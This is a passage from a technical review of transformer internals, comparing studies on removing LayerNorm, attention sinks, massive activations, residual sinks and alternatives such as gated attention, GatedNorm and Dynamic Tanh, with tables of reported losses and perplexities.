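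Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must identify which of two people a sentence refers to. Removing LayerNorm did not make the estimates more accurate. The average improvement across layers was −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082).

Later work suggests why. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinear responses in the rest of the network. The curvature of these responses was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the patched component. They regard LayerNorm as close to linear in normal operation, so removing it would leave most of the error.

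The softmax in attention remains a source of error. Edin and colleagues give the example of a head that splits its attention equally between two tokens with identical values. Lowering either token's score moves attention to the other and leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient makes both scores look unimportant, even though lowering both would change the output.

#### Easier proofs about a model's behaviour

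A fixed scale also makes it easier to prove that a prediction is stable. Without a final normalization layer, the logits are linear in the last residual vector. If one token leads another by 2 logits, and the absolute differences between their output weights add up to 100, then changing each coordinate of that vector by less than 0.02 cannot reverse their order.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses this property in a proof about a small circuit in a GPT-2-sized model that chooses between single and double closing quotation marks. The proof covers 1,280 listed prompts and every disturbance of up to 0.01 per coordinate. Removing normalization was not enough to make the proof practical. Somani also had to replace an attention head with a simple program, so the result applies to a modified model.

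### Does a trained model need LayerNorm?

Baroni and colleagues' results support the claim that GPT-2 can be fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm on familiar kinds of text, with a small increase in loss. They do not support the paper's broader conclusion that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling.

The original models clearly depend on LayerNorm, since freezing every LayerNorm layer at once breaks GPT-2 Small. The models without LayerNorm work only after training on hundreds of millions of tokens, during which their norms can even out and their weights can adjust. A computation that used LayerNorm could disappear during this training or move to another part of the network. Heimersheim takes the easy recovery as evidence that freezing the scale probably does not hide important behaviour, but confidence neurons are a counterexample.

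The experiments also provide little evidence about whether models store information in a vector's length. Without LayerNorm, a fixed scale would let blocks read the length directly, so such a code is possible in principle, but the auxiliary loss discourages it by pushing all the lengths toward the same value. Baroni and colleagues did not test whether their models used one.

#### Attempts on newer designs

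Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalization gradually from all layers at the same time, instead of in a sequence of separate removals. Each normalization layer's output starts as the usual normalized vector and shifts smoothly toward a fixed scaling. Their auxiliary loss keeps the length of the final vectors near a fixed value instead of a moving average. GPT-2 XL without any normalization then had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile, compared with 130.2 for the earlier version. The extreme failure is therefore avoidable, but the comparison does not show whether the gradual schedule or the fixed target prevented it.

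The new version still did worse than the fine-tuned control, which had a loss of 2.47. Keeping only the final normalization layer reduced the loss to 2.53. This supports the view that the final layer has a distinct role, controlling the size of the logits. On OpenWebText, however, removing that layer as well barely changed the loss, and in GPT-2 Large slightly lowered it.

Kanavalau and colleagues also tried the method while training small models, with at most 30 million parameters, on simple children's stories. These models used RMSNorm and other features of current designs. Removing all the normalization layers raised the final loss by 0.8% to 1.8%.

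Somani removed all 25 normalization layers from a newly trained model about the size of GPT-2 Small. The model used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens exactly zero attention. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the removal included 5,000 extra training steps, and no control model received the same extra training. The extra steps may therefore have hidden some of the increase in loss caused by removing normalization.

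Neither study removed RMSNorm from a large pretrained model such as Llama or Qwen. That would be a harder test, because a fixed scale has to suit every token, including those with massive activations. Kanavalau and colleagues say they have not tested their method with the kind of outliers found in modern models.

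## Deleting massive activations, or training models without them

Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed scale in GPT-2 removed the first token's long vector, but it also changed how blocks read every other token. Other experiments target massive activations directly, either by deleting them from a trained model and measuring the damage, or by training new models with a changed design and checking whether massive activations still develop. Deleting four numbers can destroy a trained model, yet several designs suppress such numbers during training with almost no loss in performance.

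### Setting the values to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations in Llama 2 7B and 13B at the layer where they first appear, then let the remaining layers run normally. Setting them to zero raised perplexity on WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles) from 5.47 to infinity in the 7B model and from 4.88 to 5,729 in the 13B model. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests fell from about 70% to about 37%, which is no better than guessing. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm.

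They also set the massive activations to their averages over 100 sequences of text. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and 4.88, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points.

The averages work as replacements because the values barely vary, and the next normalization layer removes much of the variation that remains. Even if only one of the two largest values in Llama 2 7B is a full standard deviation above its average, resetting it to the average turns the vector by only about 1.3 degrees. Later blocks therefore receive almost the same input as before. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the text.

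Zeroing the massive activations removes a constant and also rescales the token's other coordinates. In the earlier example with two values of 1,000 and 2,000, zeroing them lowers the rms from 35 to 1, so the normalization layer outputs all the other coordinates at 35 times their usual size. The token's key and value then vary with its content, in attention heads that were trained with a fixed key. Many later tokens attend heavily to this token, so the change affects them too. The collapse shows that the trained weights depend on the large values, but it does not show which of these changes causes it.

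### Models that tolerate deletion

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated both tests on a much wider range of models. The table gives WikiText perplexity for some of them, with a start-of-text marker included.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
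| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |

Replacing massive activations with their averages was close to harmless in every model, which supports the view that their exact values carry almost no information. Deleting them had no effect in some models and made others collapse completely. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, which does not use pre-norm.

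It is unclear why some models tolerate deletion and others collapse. Most of the tolerant models lack gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two sets of numbers, but Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B are tolerant despite having them, and Falcon 7B collapses even though it lacks them. Owen and colleagues see a weak tendency for models to collapse if their massive activations rise abruptly, stay level and fall abruptly across the layers, as in Llama 2 7B. Gemma 7B collapses without following this pattern.

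The test may also be too weak for some models, because it deletes the values at only one layer. In Falcon 2 11B, the values grow in several steps spread over the middle layers, and deleting them at the start raised perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. Later blocks may write them again, so the model may use the values even when deleting them does little harm. Holding them at zero in every layer would be a stronger test.

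Leaving out the start-of-text marker also prevents massive activations in some Gemma models. Without the marker, Gemma 2 9B develops none, and its perplexity rises from 6.38 to 122.60. Deleting the massive activations but keeping the marker raises perplexity only to 7.09, so most of the harm from leaving out the marker probably has another cause.

### Masking part of the first token's input to attention

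Shi and colleagues tested a milder intervention called WeMask. Starting from the layer where massive activations emerge, it sets some of the first token's coordinates to zero in the input to each attention block. It chooses the coordinates with the largest gains in the normalization layer before that block.

The gains were small. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, masking 10% of the coordinates raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, and fine-tuning with the mask in place gave 64.92. In Llama 3.1 8B, applying the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores, but fine-tuning with it raised the average by 0.4 points. Masking 70% of the coordinates at a single layer of Qwen3-4B produced a larger gain on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, raising the score from 66.2 to 74.0. The reported error ranges come from repeating each test with three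 random seeds, so they do not cover variation between training runs.

Masking the coordinates with the largest activations rather than those with the largest gains cut accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 86.7% to 29.1%. This mask changes only the input to attention, so the model must rely on massive activations at least partly through attention.

Shi and colleagues argue that WeMask helps by loosening the fixed direction of the first token's vector, but their results suggest that it leaves the massive activations mostly unchanged. Masking the 70% of coordinates with the largest gains gave an average score of 64.63, while masking all of them gave 37.89. The first-token coordinates that the model depends on must therefore be among the 30% with the smallest gains, and the massive activations are probably there too.

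The full mask did far less damage when Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the model with it. The average was then 62.24, about two points below ordinary fine-tuning, so a short period of training removed most of the dependence. But this doesn't show that the model can do without a sink, because masking every coordinate gives the first token a key and a value of zero, and a head can still attend to it without adding anything to the head's output.

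### Giving each attention head a constant key

If massive activations exist to supply a constant key, a model that already has one should not need them. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by adding a learned key k′ and a learned value v′ to every attention head. These are parameters of the model and do not come from any token. With s′ as the score of a query against k′, the head's output becomes

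(exp(s₁)v₁ + … + exp(sₙ)vₙ + exp(s′)v′) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ) + exp(s′))

They trained three versions of GPT-2 on about 2 billion tokens each: the standard model, one with a learned token at the start of every text, and one with the extra keys and values. All three reached the same validation score of 3.04. The paper calls this score a perplexity, but it is almost certainly a loss, because GPT-2's perplexity would be much higher. Massive activations developed in the first two models but not in the third, where most of the attention went to the extra keys, even in the first layer.

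*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* separates the roles of the key and the value by comparing Llama-style models with about 60 million non-embedding parameters, trained on 5 billion tokens. The table gives the sink ratio for the added item and for the first ordinary token.

| Added to each head or text | Sink ratio, added item (%) | Sink ratio, first token (%) | Loss | Massive activations |
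|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.18 | 3.73 | Yes |
| Learned token at the start | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 | Yes, at the learned token |
| Learned key and value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 | No |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 | No |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53 | 3.73 | Yes |

Adding a learned key is enough to train a model without massive activations, even when the key's value is zero and attending to it adds nothing to the output. This is good evidence that attention sinks let a head do nothing. Adding a learned token doesn't have the same effect, probably because each head must compute the token's key from its vector in the residual stream. Massive activations are a way to make that vector constant.

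The key also has to be learned. When Sun, Chen and colleagues fixed both the key and the value at zero, massive activations still developed. A zero key always gets a score of zero, so to give it 80% of the attention when there are 99 other tokens, a head would have to lower the other tokens' scores to about −6. A learned key can get a higher score, which may be why it works better.

Fixing v′ at a vector of length 20 instead of zero lowered the sink ratio for the added key from 73.34% to 1.51%, raised the ratio for the first token to 25.88%, and brought back massive activations. A head that attends to the added key must now add a large vector to its output, so it can no longer use that key to keep its output near zero.

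Removing the need for a sink also prevents massive activations. The billion-parameter model that the same study trained without softmax had none, and its sink ratio was 2.46%, compared with 45.11% for the softmax version. The loss was slightly higher without softmax, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

#### A failure in a larger model

Owen and colleagues found that learned keys and values do not always prevent massive activations. They did in GPT-2, trained on 50 billion tokens. In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, the peak activation rose from 1,416 to 1,512. Attention went to the added key in layers 3 to 6 and returned to the start-of-text marker in later layers.

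The Llama design cannot be the whole reason, because the 60-million-parameter models share it. The longer training, the larger size or the marker at the start of every document could each have made the difference, but no one has varied these separately.

The same experiments tested a method that rescales the weights during training to control their spread. It lowered the peak to 235 and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 50.3% to 52.5%. Owen and colleagues still count this model as having massive activations, because its median activation also fell, to 0.2, and the peak remained more than 1,000 times the median. When learned keys and values were added to this method, the peak was 158 and the median 0.7, so the model no longer met the definition.

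### Changing the design of a 7B model

Sun, Canziani and colleagues did the largest set of training runs, using Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and changing one part of the design at a time. They report a training length of 100 billion tokens, but the settings in their appendix (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) amount to 10 billion. Their sink ratio is the share of attention heads that give, on average, more than 30% of their attention to at least one token in the first half of a 64-token text.

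| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Peri-norm (normalized block outputs) | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Normalized outputs, queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Gate per head, from the current state | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Gate per channel, from the current state | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Single gate per token, from the current state | 10.2 | 31.2 | 316 |
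| Gate per head, same for every token | 10.1 | 41.3 | 1,884 |

#### Other kinds of normalization

Changing the normalization layers reduced the peak activation by a factor of 7 to 41, but the attention sinks remained. In peri-norm, the second normalization layer limits how much a block can add to each coordinate of the residual stream in one step. In this model, the limit is 64 if the gains are 1.

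But peri-norm does not guarantee small activations, because its gains can grow. Gemma 3 normalizes its block outputs, yet Owen and colleagues note that its activations can exceed 65,536, roughly the limit of a common 16-bit number format. They cite an analysis that traces these large values to the output normalization.

The third design in the table normalizes only the queries, keys and block outputs, not the block inputs. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take its peak of 92 to confirm that pre-norm models produce massive activations in order to influence queries and keys. A simpler possible explanation is that the values and feed-forward blocks in this design receive the raw stream, so an activation in the thousands would reach them at full size and could severely disrupt the computation.

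Dynamic Tanh replaces each normalization layer with a function that treats every coordinate separately:

DynamicTanh(x) = g ⊙ tanh(αx) + b

Here α is a learned number, and tanh maps any input into the range from −1 to 1. With α = 1, an input of 3 gives 0.995 and an input of 3,000 gives 1, so making an activation much larger barely changes the output. It also doesn't shrink the token's other coordinates, whereas in RMSNorm it would. Massive activations therefore lose the effect that makes them useful in a pre-norm model. The sink ratio still rose to 61%, so the model must mark the first token in some other way.

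Owen and colleagues also trained their billion-parameter model with Dynamic Tanh. The peak activation fell from 1,416 to 47, and attention remained concentrated, though less strongly. Average accuracy was 49.9%, compared with 50.3% for the standard model.

#### Gates on the attention output

A gate multiplies the output of an attention head by a learned factor. If the factor depends on the current token's vector, the gate can reduce the head's output when it isn't useful. Such gates nearly eliminated attention sinks and cut the peak activation about twentyfold, without worsening perplexity. A gate with the same factor for every token can't respond to context, and it left most sinks in place. Gates that depended only on a token's position or its original embedding did little better.

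These results fit the idea that a sink is a makeshift gate. The single gate shared by all heads reduced the peak to 316, but 31.2% of heads still had a sink, presumably because heads in the same block need their outputs turned down at different times.

#### Other feed-forward blocks

The multiplying feed-forward block writes massive activations efficiently, but they can also form without it. The peak activation was 3,369 with the older two-matrix design, and the sink ratio was 69.3%. The peak was 688 when a single linear layer replaced each feed-forward block, and 637 with attention blocks alone. Without a strong amplifier, the values build up gradually over many layers.

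#### The size of each head

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the head dimension, the number of coordinates in each query and key. In one series they kept 32 heads, so smaller heads reduced total attention capacity. In another they kept total capacity fixed by using more heads when the heads were smaller.

| Head dimension | Sink ratio, 32 heads (%) | Peak, 32 heads | Sink ratio, fixed capacity (%) | Peak, fixed capacity |
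|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1 | 291 | 11.0 | 1,205 |
| 16 | 9.8 | 315 | 30.8 | 1,750 |
| 32 | 27.9 | 829 | 41.1 | 1,916 |
| 64 | 37.7 | 2,112 | 44.1 | 2,523 |
| 128 | 46.0 | 3,818 | 46.0 | 3,818 |

In both series, sinks became more common as heads got larger. The proposed explanation is that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys, so queries can match it without matching the others. However, the models with small heads also predicted text less well. Perplexity was 11.3 with 32 heads of dimension 8 and 10.7 with 512 heads of that size, compared with 10.1 for the standard design. Some of the drop in sinks may therefore be due to the models being weaker rather than to their heads having less room.

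#### Training only on late positions

In the last series, the model still read each text from the beginning, but the training loss covered only a chosen range of positions.

| Positions in the loss | Perplexity | Sink ratio (%) | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–256 | 12.4 | 42.1 | 5,411 |
| 1–4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| 1,024–4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| 1,024–5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 42,365 |
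| 2,048–4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |
| 2,048–6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 30,634 |

Leaving out the early positions cut the sink ratio to between 1% and 13%, while the peak rose to between about 7,000 and 42,000. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help with short-range prediction. A head that specializes in nearby words can use the first token to ignore everything further away.

This conclusion is less certain because the sink ratio was measured on 64-token texts for every model, and the late-position models were never trained to make predictions so early in a text. Those models may have sinks at the positions they were trained on. Measuring their attention at positions beyond 2,048 would settle this.

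The huge peaks probably matter less than they seem to. If the other 4,095 coordinates are about 1 in size, a single value of 3,818 accounts for 99.97% of the vector's squared length. Making it ten times larger hardly changes the direction that the next block receives. That block's output therefore depends little on whether the peak is 4,000 or 40,000, so the peak's size may vary widely for reasons unrelated to sinks.

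### Forcing blocks to read the large coordinates

Later blocks could cancel massive activations soon after they appear, but most don't. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) propose that these blocks hardly read the massive coordinates. They compared the weights that read each coordinate in three Llama models and one Qwen model. At the layer that reads it least, a typical massive coordinate had a squared weight only 28% to 43% of the average in the matrices that compute attention values. They use a loose definition of "massive", which includes any coordinate that ever exceeds five times the median.

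The matrices that compute keys read these coordinates much more strongly, at about 70% to 90% of the average. We would expect this from a sink, which needs a recognizable key and a value close to zero.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then trained versions of a 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model in which some blocks had to use every coordinate. They kept the value matrix in these blocks orthogonal, so it could not discard any direction in its input. Perplexity rose from 14.21 to 14.67 when the value matrix was random and fixed, and to 14.24 when it was trainable. In both cases massive activations became weaker but did not disappear, and other matrices came to discard the large coordinates instead.

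A third version fixed the two input matrices of every feed-forward block at random values. It still had massive activations, and its perplexity improved to 13.67. The improvement is surprising because so many of the model's weights could not learn. Repeated runs would be needed to rule out a side effect of the initialization or the learning rate.

### Dependence without necessity

Deleting massive activations and retraining a model without them give different results because deletion keeps weights that were fitted to those activations, while retraining lets the weights adjust to a design in which large values are less useful. A trained model can therefore depend completely on massive activations that a differently trained model never develops.

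Models come to depend on the new designs in the same way. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that removing the learned keys after training causes a large drop in performance, although models trained without them do just as well. Adding gates late can also lower performance. They did no harm when Sun, Canziani and colleagues included them from the start, but when Shi and colleagues added them to Qwen3-4B during fine-tuning, the average score on five benchmarks was 69.8, compared with 73.2 for ordinary fine-tuning.

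The evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations is fairly strong. The model with normalized outputs, queries and keys had sinks in 42% of its heads and a peak activation of 92, below the usual threshold of 100. Two groups also found sinks alongside low peaks with Dynamic Tanh. The evidence for massive activations without sinks is weaker, because it depends on the late-position models and their 64-token test. Neither result changes the account of ordinary pre-norm models, in which massive activations supply the sink's key.

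Sun, Canziani and colleagues report only one run for each setting. Large effects, such as the fall in sink ratio from 46% to 6%, are unlikely to be chance, especially where related settings agree. But perplexities of 9.8, 10.0 and 10.1 may differ by no more than two runs of the same design would, so they don't establish which design is better. The peaks are even harder to compare, because each is a single extreme value. Doubling the training data for the standard model lowered its peak from 3,818 to 1,848 and raised its sink ratio to 63.3%, so a twofold difference in peak is weak evidence that one design differs from another.

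Equal perplexity is also limited evidence that a design has no drawbacks. In the GPT-2 experiments, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that adding learned keys and values made no difference to validation perplexity. When Owen and colleagues tested the same change on HellaSwag, the modified model scored lower than the original throughout training.

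## Outlier dimensions that rescale the other features

Some large values remained in the residual stream even in the designs that removed massive activations. In many models, a few fixed coordinates are unusually large at nearly all tokens. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call these coordinates residual sinks and propose that they matter because they affect the divisor in RMSNorm. A large coordinate raises the vector's rms, so normalization shrinks all the other features, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling. Confidence neurons use the same divisor at the last layer, but a residual sink would affect every block that reads the stream.

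### Residual sinks in four models

Qiu and colleagues ran the same texts through four large open models and looked for each kind of outlier.

| Model | Attention sinks | Massive activations | Residual sinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weak | No | Yes |
| GPT-OSS | Only on learned sinks | No | Yes |

In Qwen3-235B, coordinates 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000 at the first token. Coordinate 1423 is also large at most other tokens, so a single coordinate can hold both a massive activation and a residual sink.

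Qwen3-Next gates its attention outputs, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, has learned attention sinks. Both designs remove the need for massive activations at the first token, but residual sinks remain. In Qwen3-Next, the largest activation is only 38.5, yet coordinate 1572 is larger than all the others across tokens. Residual sinks also persisted in a small model that Qiu and colleagues trained with linear attention, which has no softmax. Softmax therefore cannot be the only cause of residual sinks, which makes RMSNorm the more likely cause.

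### How one coordinate shrinks the rest

If one coordinate's absolute value is a fraction r of a vector's norm, then by Pythagoras the other coordinates together have √(1 − r²) of the norm. RMSNorm gives the whole vector a fixed length, so the other coordinates are √(1 − r²) times the size they would be without the outlier.

The outlier itself would still dominate the output if its gain were 1. Qiu and colleagues therefore assume that its gain is at most a small fraction δ of the largest gain, g_max, and prove that

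rms(RMSNorm(h)) ≤ g_max · √((1 − r²) + δ²r²)

When δ is close to zero, this limit falls as the outlier grows. The table shows the effect in a vector of 2,048 coordinates where every ordinary coordinate has size 1.

| Size of the outlier | Share of the norm, r | Scale of the other features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 93 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| 317 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

The measured gains fit the assumption. Most are close to 1, but those for outlier coordinates are around 0.006. With that gain, the outlier of 93 in the table enters the next block at about 0.24, smaller than an ordinary coordinate at 0.44. The outlier itself therefore has little direct effect on the block, just as a sink token with a small value vector adds little to an attention head's output.

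In this account, the outlier's size carries a usable signal that sets how strongly the next block responds to the other features but adds no content of its own. The effect on a block's output can be larger than the table shows. If a feed-forward block's output grows with the square of its input, scaling the input by 0.44 scales the output by 0.19.

### Clipping outliers during training

Qiu and colleagues tested their account by training models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. In some runs, they clipped the residual stream, replacing any value above a threshold with the threshold. In others, they changed the feed-forward blocks or the normalization layers. Gated attention reduces attention sinks and massive activations, so the gated models mostly isolate the effect of residual sinks.

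| Attention | Other change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | Clipping at 100 or 10 | – | Diverged |
| Ordinary | Sigmoid in feed-forward blocks | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | Sigmoid in feed-forward blocks | 800 | 1.955 |
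| Gated | Learned scaling before normalization | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated | Gate after normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

With ordinary attention, clipping at 100 made training diverge, and clipping at 1,000 caused frequent loss spikes and raised the final loss by 0.006. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from interfering with attention sinks and massive activations, and much less from interfering with residual sinks.

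Clipping is an imperfect test of rescaling, because rescaling depends on the ratio between the outlier and the other coordinates. A model could stay under a low threshold and keep the same ratio by shrinking its whole residual stream. A clipped value also normally passes no gradient back, so clipping can disrupt training even if the large value is unnecessary.

The sigmoid runs avoid this second problem. In these models, one of the two factors in each feed-forward neuron stays between 0 and 1, so the block's output can no longer grow with the square of its input. This raised the loss by 0.011 with ordinary attention and slightly lowered it with gated attention. Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that feed-forward blocks that produce large values do better because they support rescaling. But the sigmoid's disadvantage disappeared once attention had a gate, before any change to the normalization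 layers, so this result, too, is stronger evidence about attention than about residual sinks.

### Supplying the rescaling another way

If the model needs outliers only for rescaling, giving it another way to rescale should make them smaller. Qiu and colleagues tried two methods.

The simpler one, PreAffine, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number just before normalization. A coordinate of 13 multiplied by 7.2 has the same effect on the divisor as an outlier of 93, but the residual stream only needs to contain the 13. One learned multiplier reached 7.19, while the ordinary gain for the same coordinate was 0.06. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell by 0.003. PreAffine in effect moves the outlier from the residual stream into a parameter, although the large value still appears inside the normalization layer.

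The other method, GatedNorm, removes the need for an outlier at that point too. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the normalized vector y and multiplies the two together:

y′ = sigmoid(W₂ · swish(W₁ · y)) ⊙ y

Here swish is another name for SiLU, and the matrices W₁ and W₂ pass the vector through only 16 intermediate numbers. The gates add 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model. They lowered the largest activation to 430 and reduced the loss by 0.006. The gains were also in a more normal range, and the one furthest from 1 was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in a model without these gates.

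Loss differences of 0.003 to 0.006 could be noise, since Qiu and colleagues report one loss for each setting. But GatedNorm also lowered the loss with linear attention and with a mix of linear and ordinary attention. It helped in two larger mixture-of-experts models too, which send each token through only a few of their many feed-forward networks. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8, and PreAffine raised it to 53.0. Almost 40% of GatedNorm's gain came from one maths test.

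Outliers make activations harder to store in low-precision formats, which is one practical reason to reduce them. Moving the outliers into a parameter, as PreAffine does, did not solve this problem. When Qiu and colleagues cut the weights and activations of the 24.6-billion-parameter model to 4 bits, using a method that evens out their ranges, the average score fell by 2.8 points with PreAffine, 1.5 with gated attention alone and 1.2 with GatedNorm.

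*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes a less favourable outside trial of gated RMSNorm, run during the development of a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters. Activations became smaller, but outliers remained. Also replacing the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted sum stabilized the activations, with no observed loss of performance. The gates slowed training by about 5%, so the team instead chose an auxiliary loss that penalizes large outputs from the feed-forward networks.

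### The disagreement over Dynamic Tanh

If models need outlier-driven rescaling, replacing RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh should make them train worse, because Dynamic Tanh treats each coordinate separately. It did in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, where the model diverged at the baseline's learning rate of 0.0043 and at 0.001. At 0.0005 it trained to a loss of 2.216, with a largest activation of 73. That loss is 0.252 higher than the ordinary baseline's. Qiu and colleagues report an increase of 0.259, which is the gap from the baseline with gated attention.

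Dynamic Tanh matched the baseline in the March 2026 run by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Transformers without Normalization*, also found almost no difference in four Llama models. The table compares these results with those of two other groups. A positive gap means Dynamic Tanh did worse than RMSNorm.

| Source | Parameters | Training tokens | Learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | Learning rate, RMSNorm | Loss gap |
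|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 7B and 13B | 200B | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | +0.01 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 34B and 70B | 200B | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | 7B | 10B or 100B | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | −0.01 |
| *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* | 1B | 20B | Tuned | Tuned | +0.017 |
| *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* | 374M | 7.5B | From 1B model | From 1B model | +0.083 |
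| Qiu and colleagues | 2B | 120B | 0.0005 | 0.0043 | +0.252 |

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because the gap is much larger in the 2B model than in either the 1B or the 7B model. The amount of training data doesn't explain it either, since Zhu and colleagues trained on more tokens than Qiu and colleagues did.

The learning rate is a better candidate. Qiu and colleagues compared a Dynamic Tanh model with a baseline trained at almost nine times its learning rate, and a low learning rate can worsen the loss of any design. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues cut the learning rate of their ordinary pre-norm model from 0.0003 to 0.000075, its perplexity rose from 10.1 to 11.8, a loss increase of about 0.16. That model was larger and trained with different settings, so the figure doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that much of the 0.252 could come from the learning rate alone.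 *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* reports that the variance of activations in Dynamic Tanh models grows sharply at higher learning rates, which would explain why they need lower ones.

The rest of the recipe matters too. Zhu and colleagues multiply the embeddings by a learned number that starts at the square root of the model's width, and they found that training went poorly without it. They also tuned the starting value of α, the number that scales each input before the tanh. At a width of 2,048, the width of the 2B model, the best starting values were 1.0 in attention blocks and 0.5 elsewhere. Qiu and colleagues describe a search over learning rates, but not over these settings. Owen and colleagues followed the recommended recipe in their 1B model and still found that most choices for the spread of the initial weights gave drastically worse results. Jiachen Zhu and Yann LeCun worked on both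 the original method and the March 2026 study, so experience with the recipe may have helped in that study.

Dynamic Tanh can outperform RMSNorm when training data is scarce. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) trained models of 64 million parameters. With 1 million training tokens, Dynamic Tanh had a validation loss of 6.819, compared with 9.317 for RMSNorm, because it limited how much the model memorized. With 118 million tokens, Dynamic Tanh had the higher loss, 4.313 compared with 3.635.

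Researchers could settle the disagreement by training the 2B model with RMSNorm and with Dynamic Tanh at the same series of learning rates, using the full recipe from Zhu and colleagues and several random seeds. If the gap at a learning rate of 0.0005 shrank to about 0.01, the learning rate and the recipe would explain most of the reported gap. If it stayed near 0.25, the loss of rescaling would be a much more plausible cause.

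One comparison at a single learning rate supports the rescaling account. With gated attention and a learning rate of 0.002, adding a gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer lowered the loss from 2.041 to 1.969. This improvement of 0.072 is 12 times the improvement from the same kind of gate with RMSNorm. We would expect this if RMSNorm already provides some rescaling and Dynamic Tanh doesn't. But the gate could also help Dynamic Tanh in other ways, such as making up for a poor starting value of α.

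### Rescaling each token or stabilizing training

An outlier can rescale tokens' features by different amounts only if its share of the norm differs between tokens. If the share were always 0.9, every token's features would shrink to 0.44 of their size, and the gains could do the same without an outlier. Qiu and colleagues point out that residual sinks appear in the same coordinates whatever the input, and infer that they don't carry information about the text. That observation doesn't establish whether the sinks' sizes vary enough to rescale tokens differently.

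The best evidence for token-by-token rescaling comes from a version of GatedNorm with only one gate per token. Like an outlier, this gate can only scale a token's features by a single factor. It reduced residual sinks about as much as separate gates for each coordinate did, as the rescaling account predicts. But it barely improved the loss, so most of GatedNorm's benefit comes from adjusting coordinates separately, which an outlier cannot do.

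Other results are also consistent with rescaling helping training. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model without GatedNorm or PreAffine, outliers grew quickly early in training and then shrank as the learning rate fell. With GatedNorm, they did not surge early. The clipping and Dynamic Tanh runs also differed most clearly in whether they trained at all. Qiu and colleagues say they did not investigate why rescaling is necessary for effective training.

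Even a constant residual sink could be useful, as a reference coordinate that gives blocks some information about the vector's length. Suppose the outlier is always 93 and the rest of the vector has length 45 at one token and 90 at another. After normalization, the rest of the vector is about 1.6 times as long at the second token as at the first.

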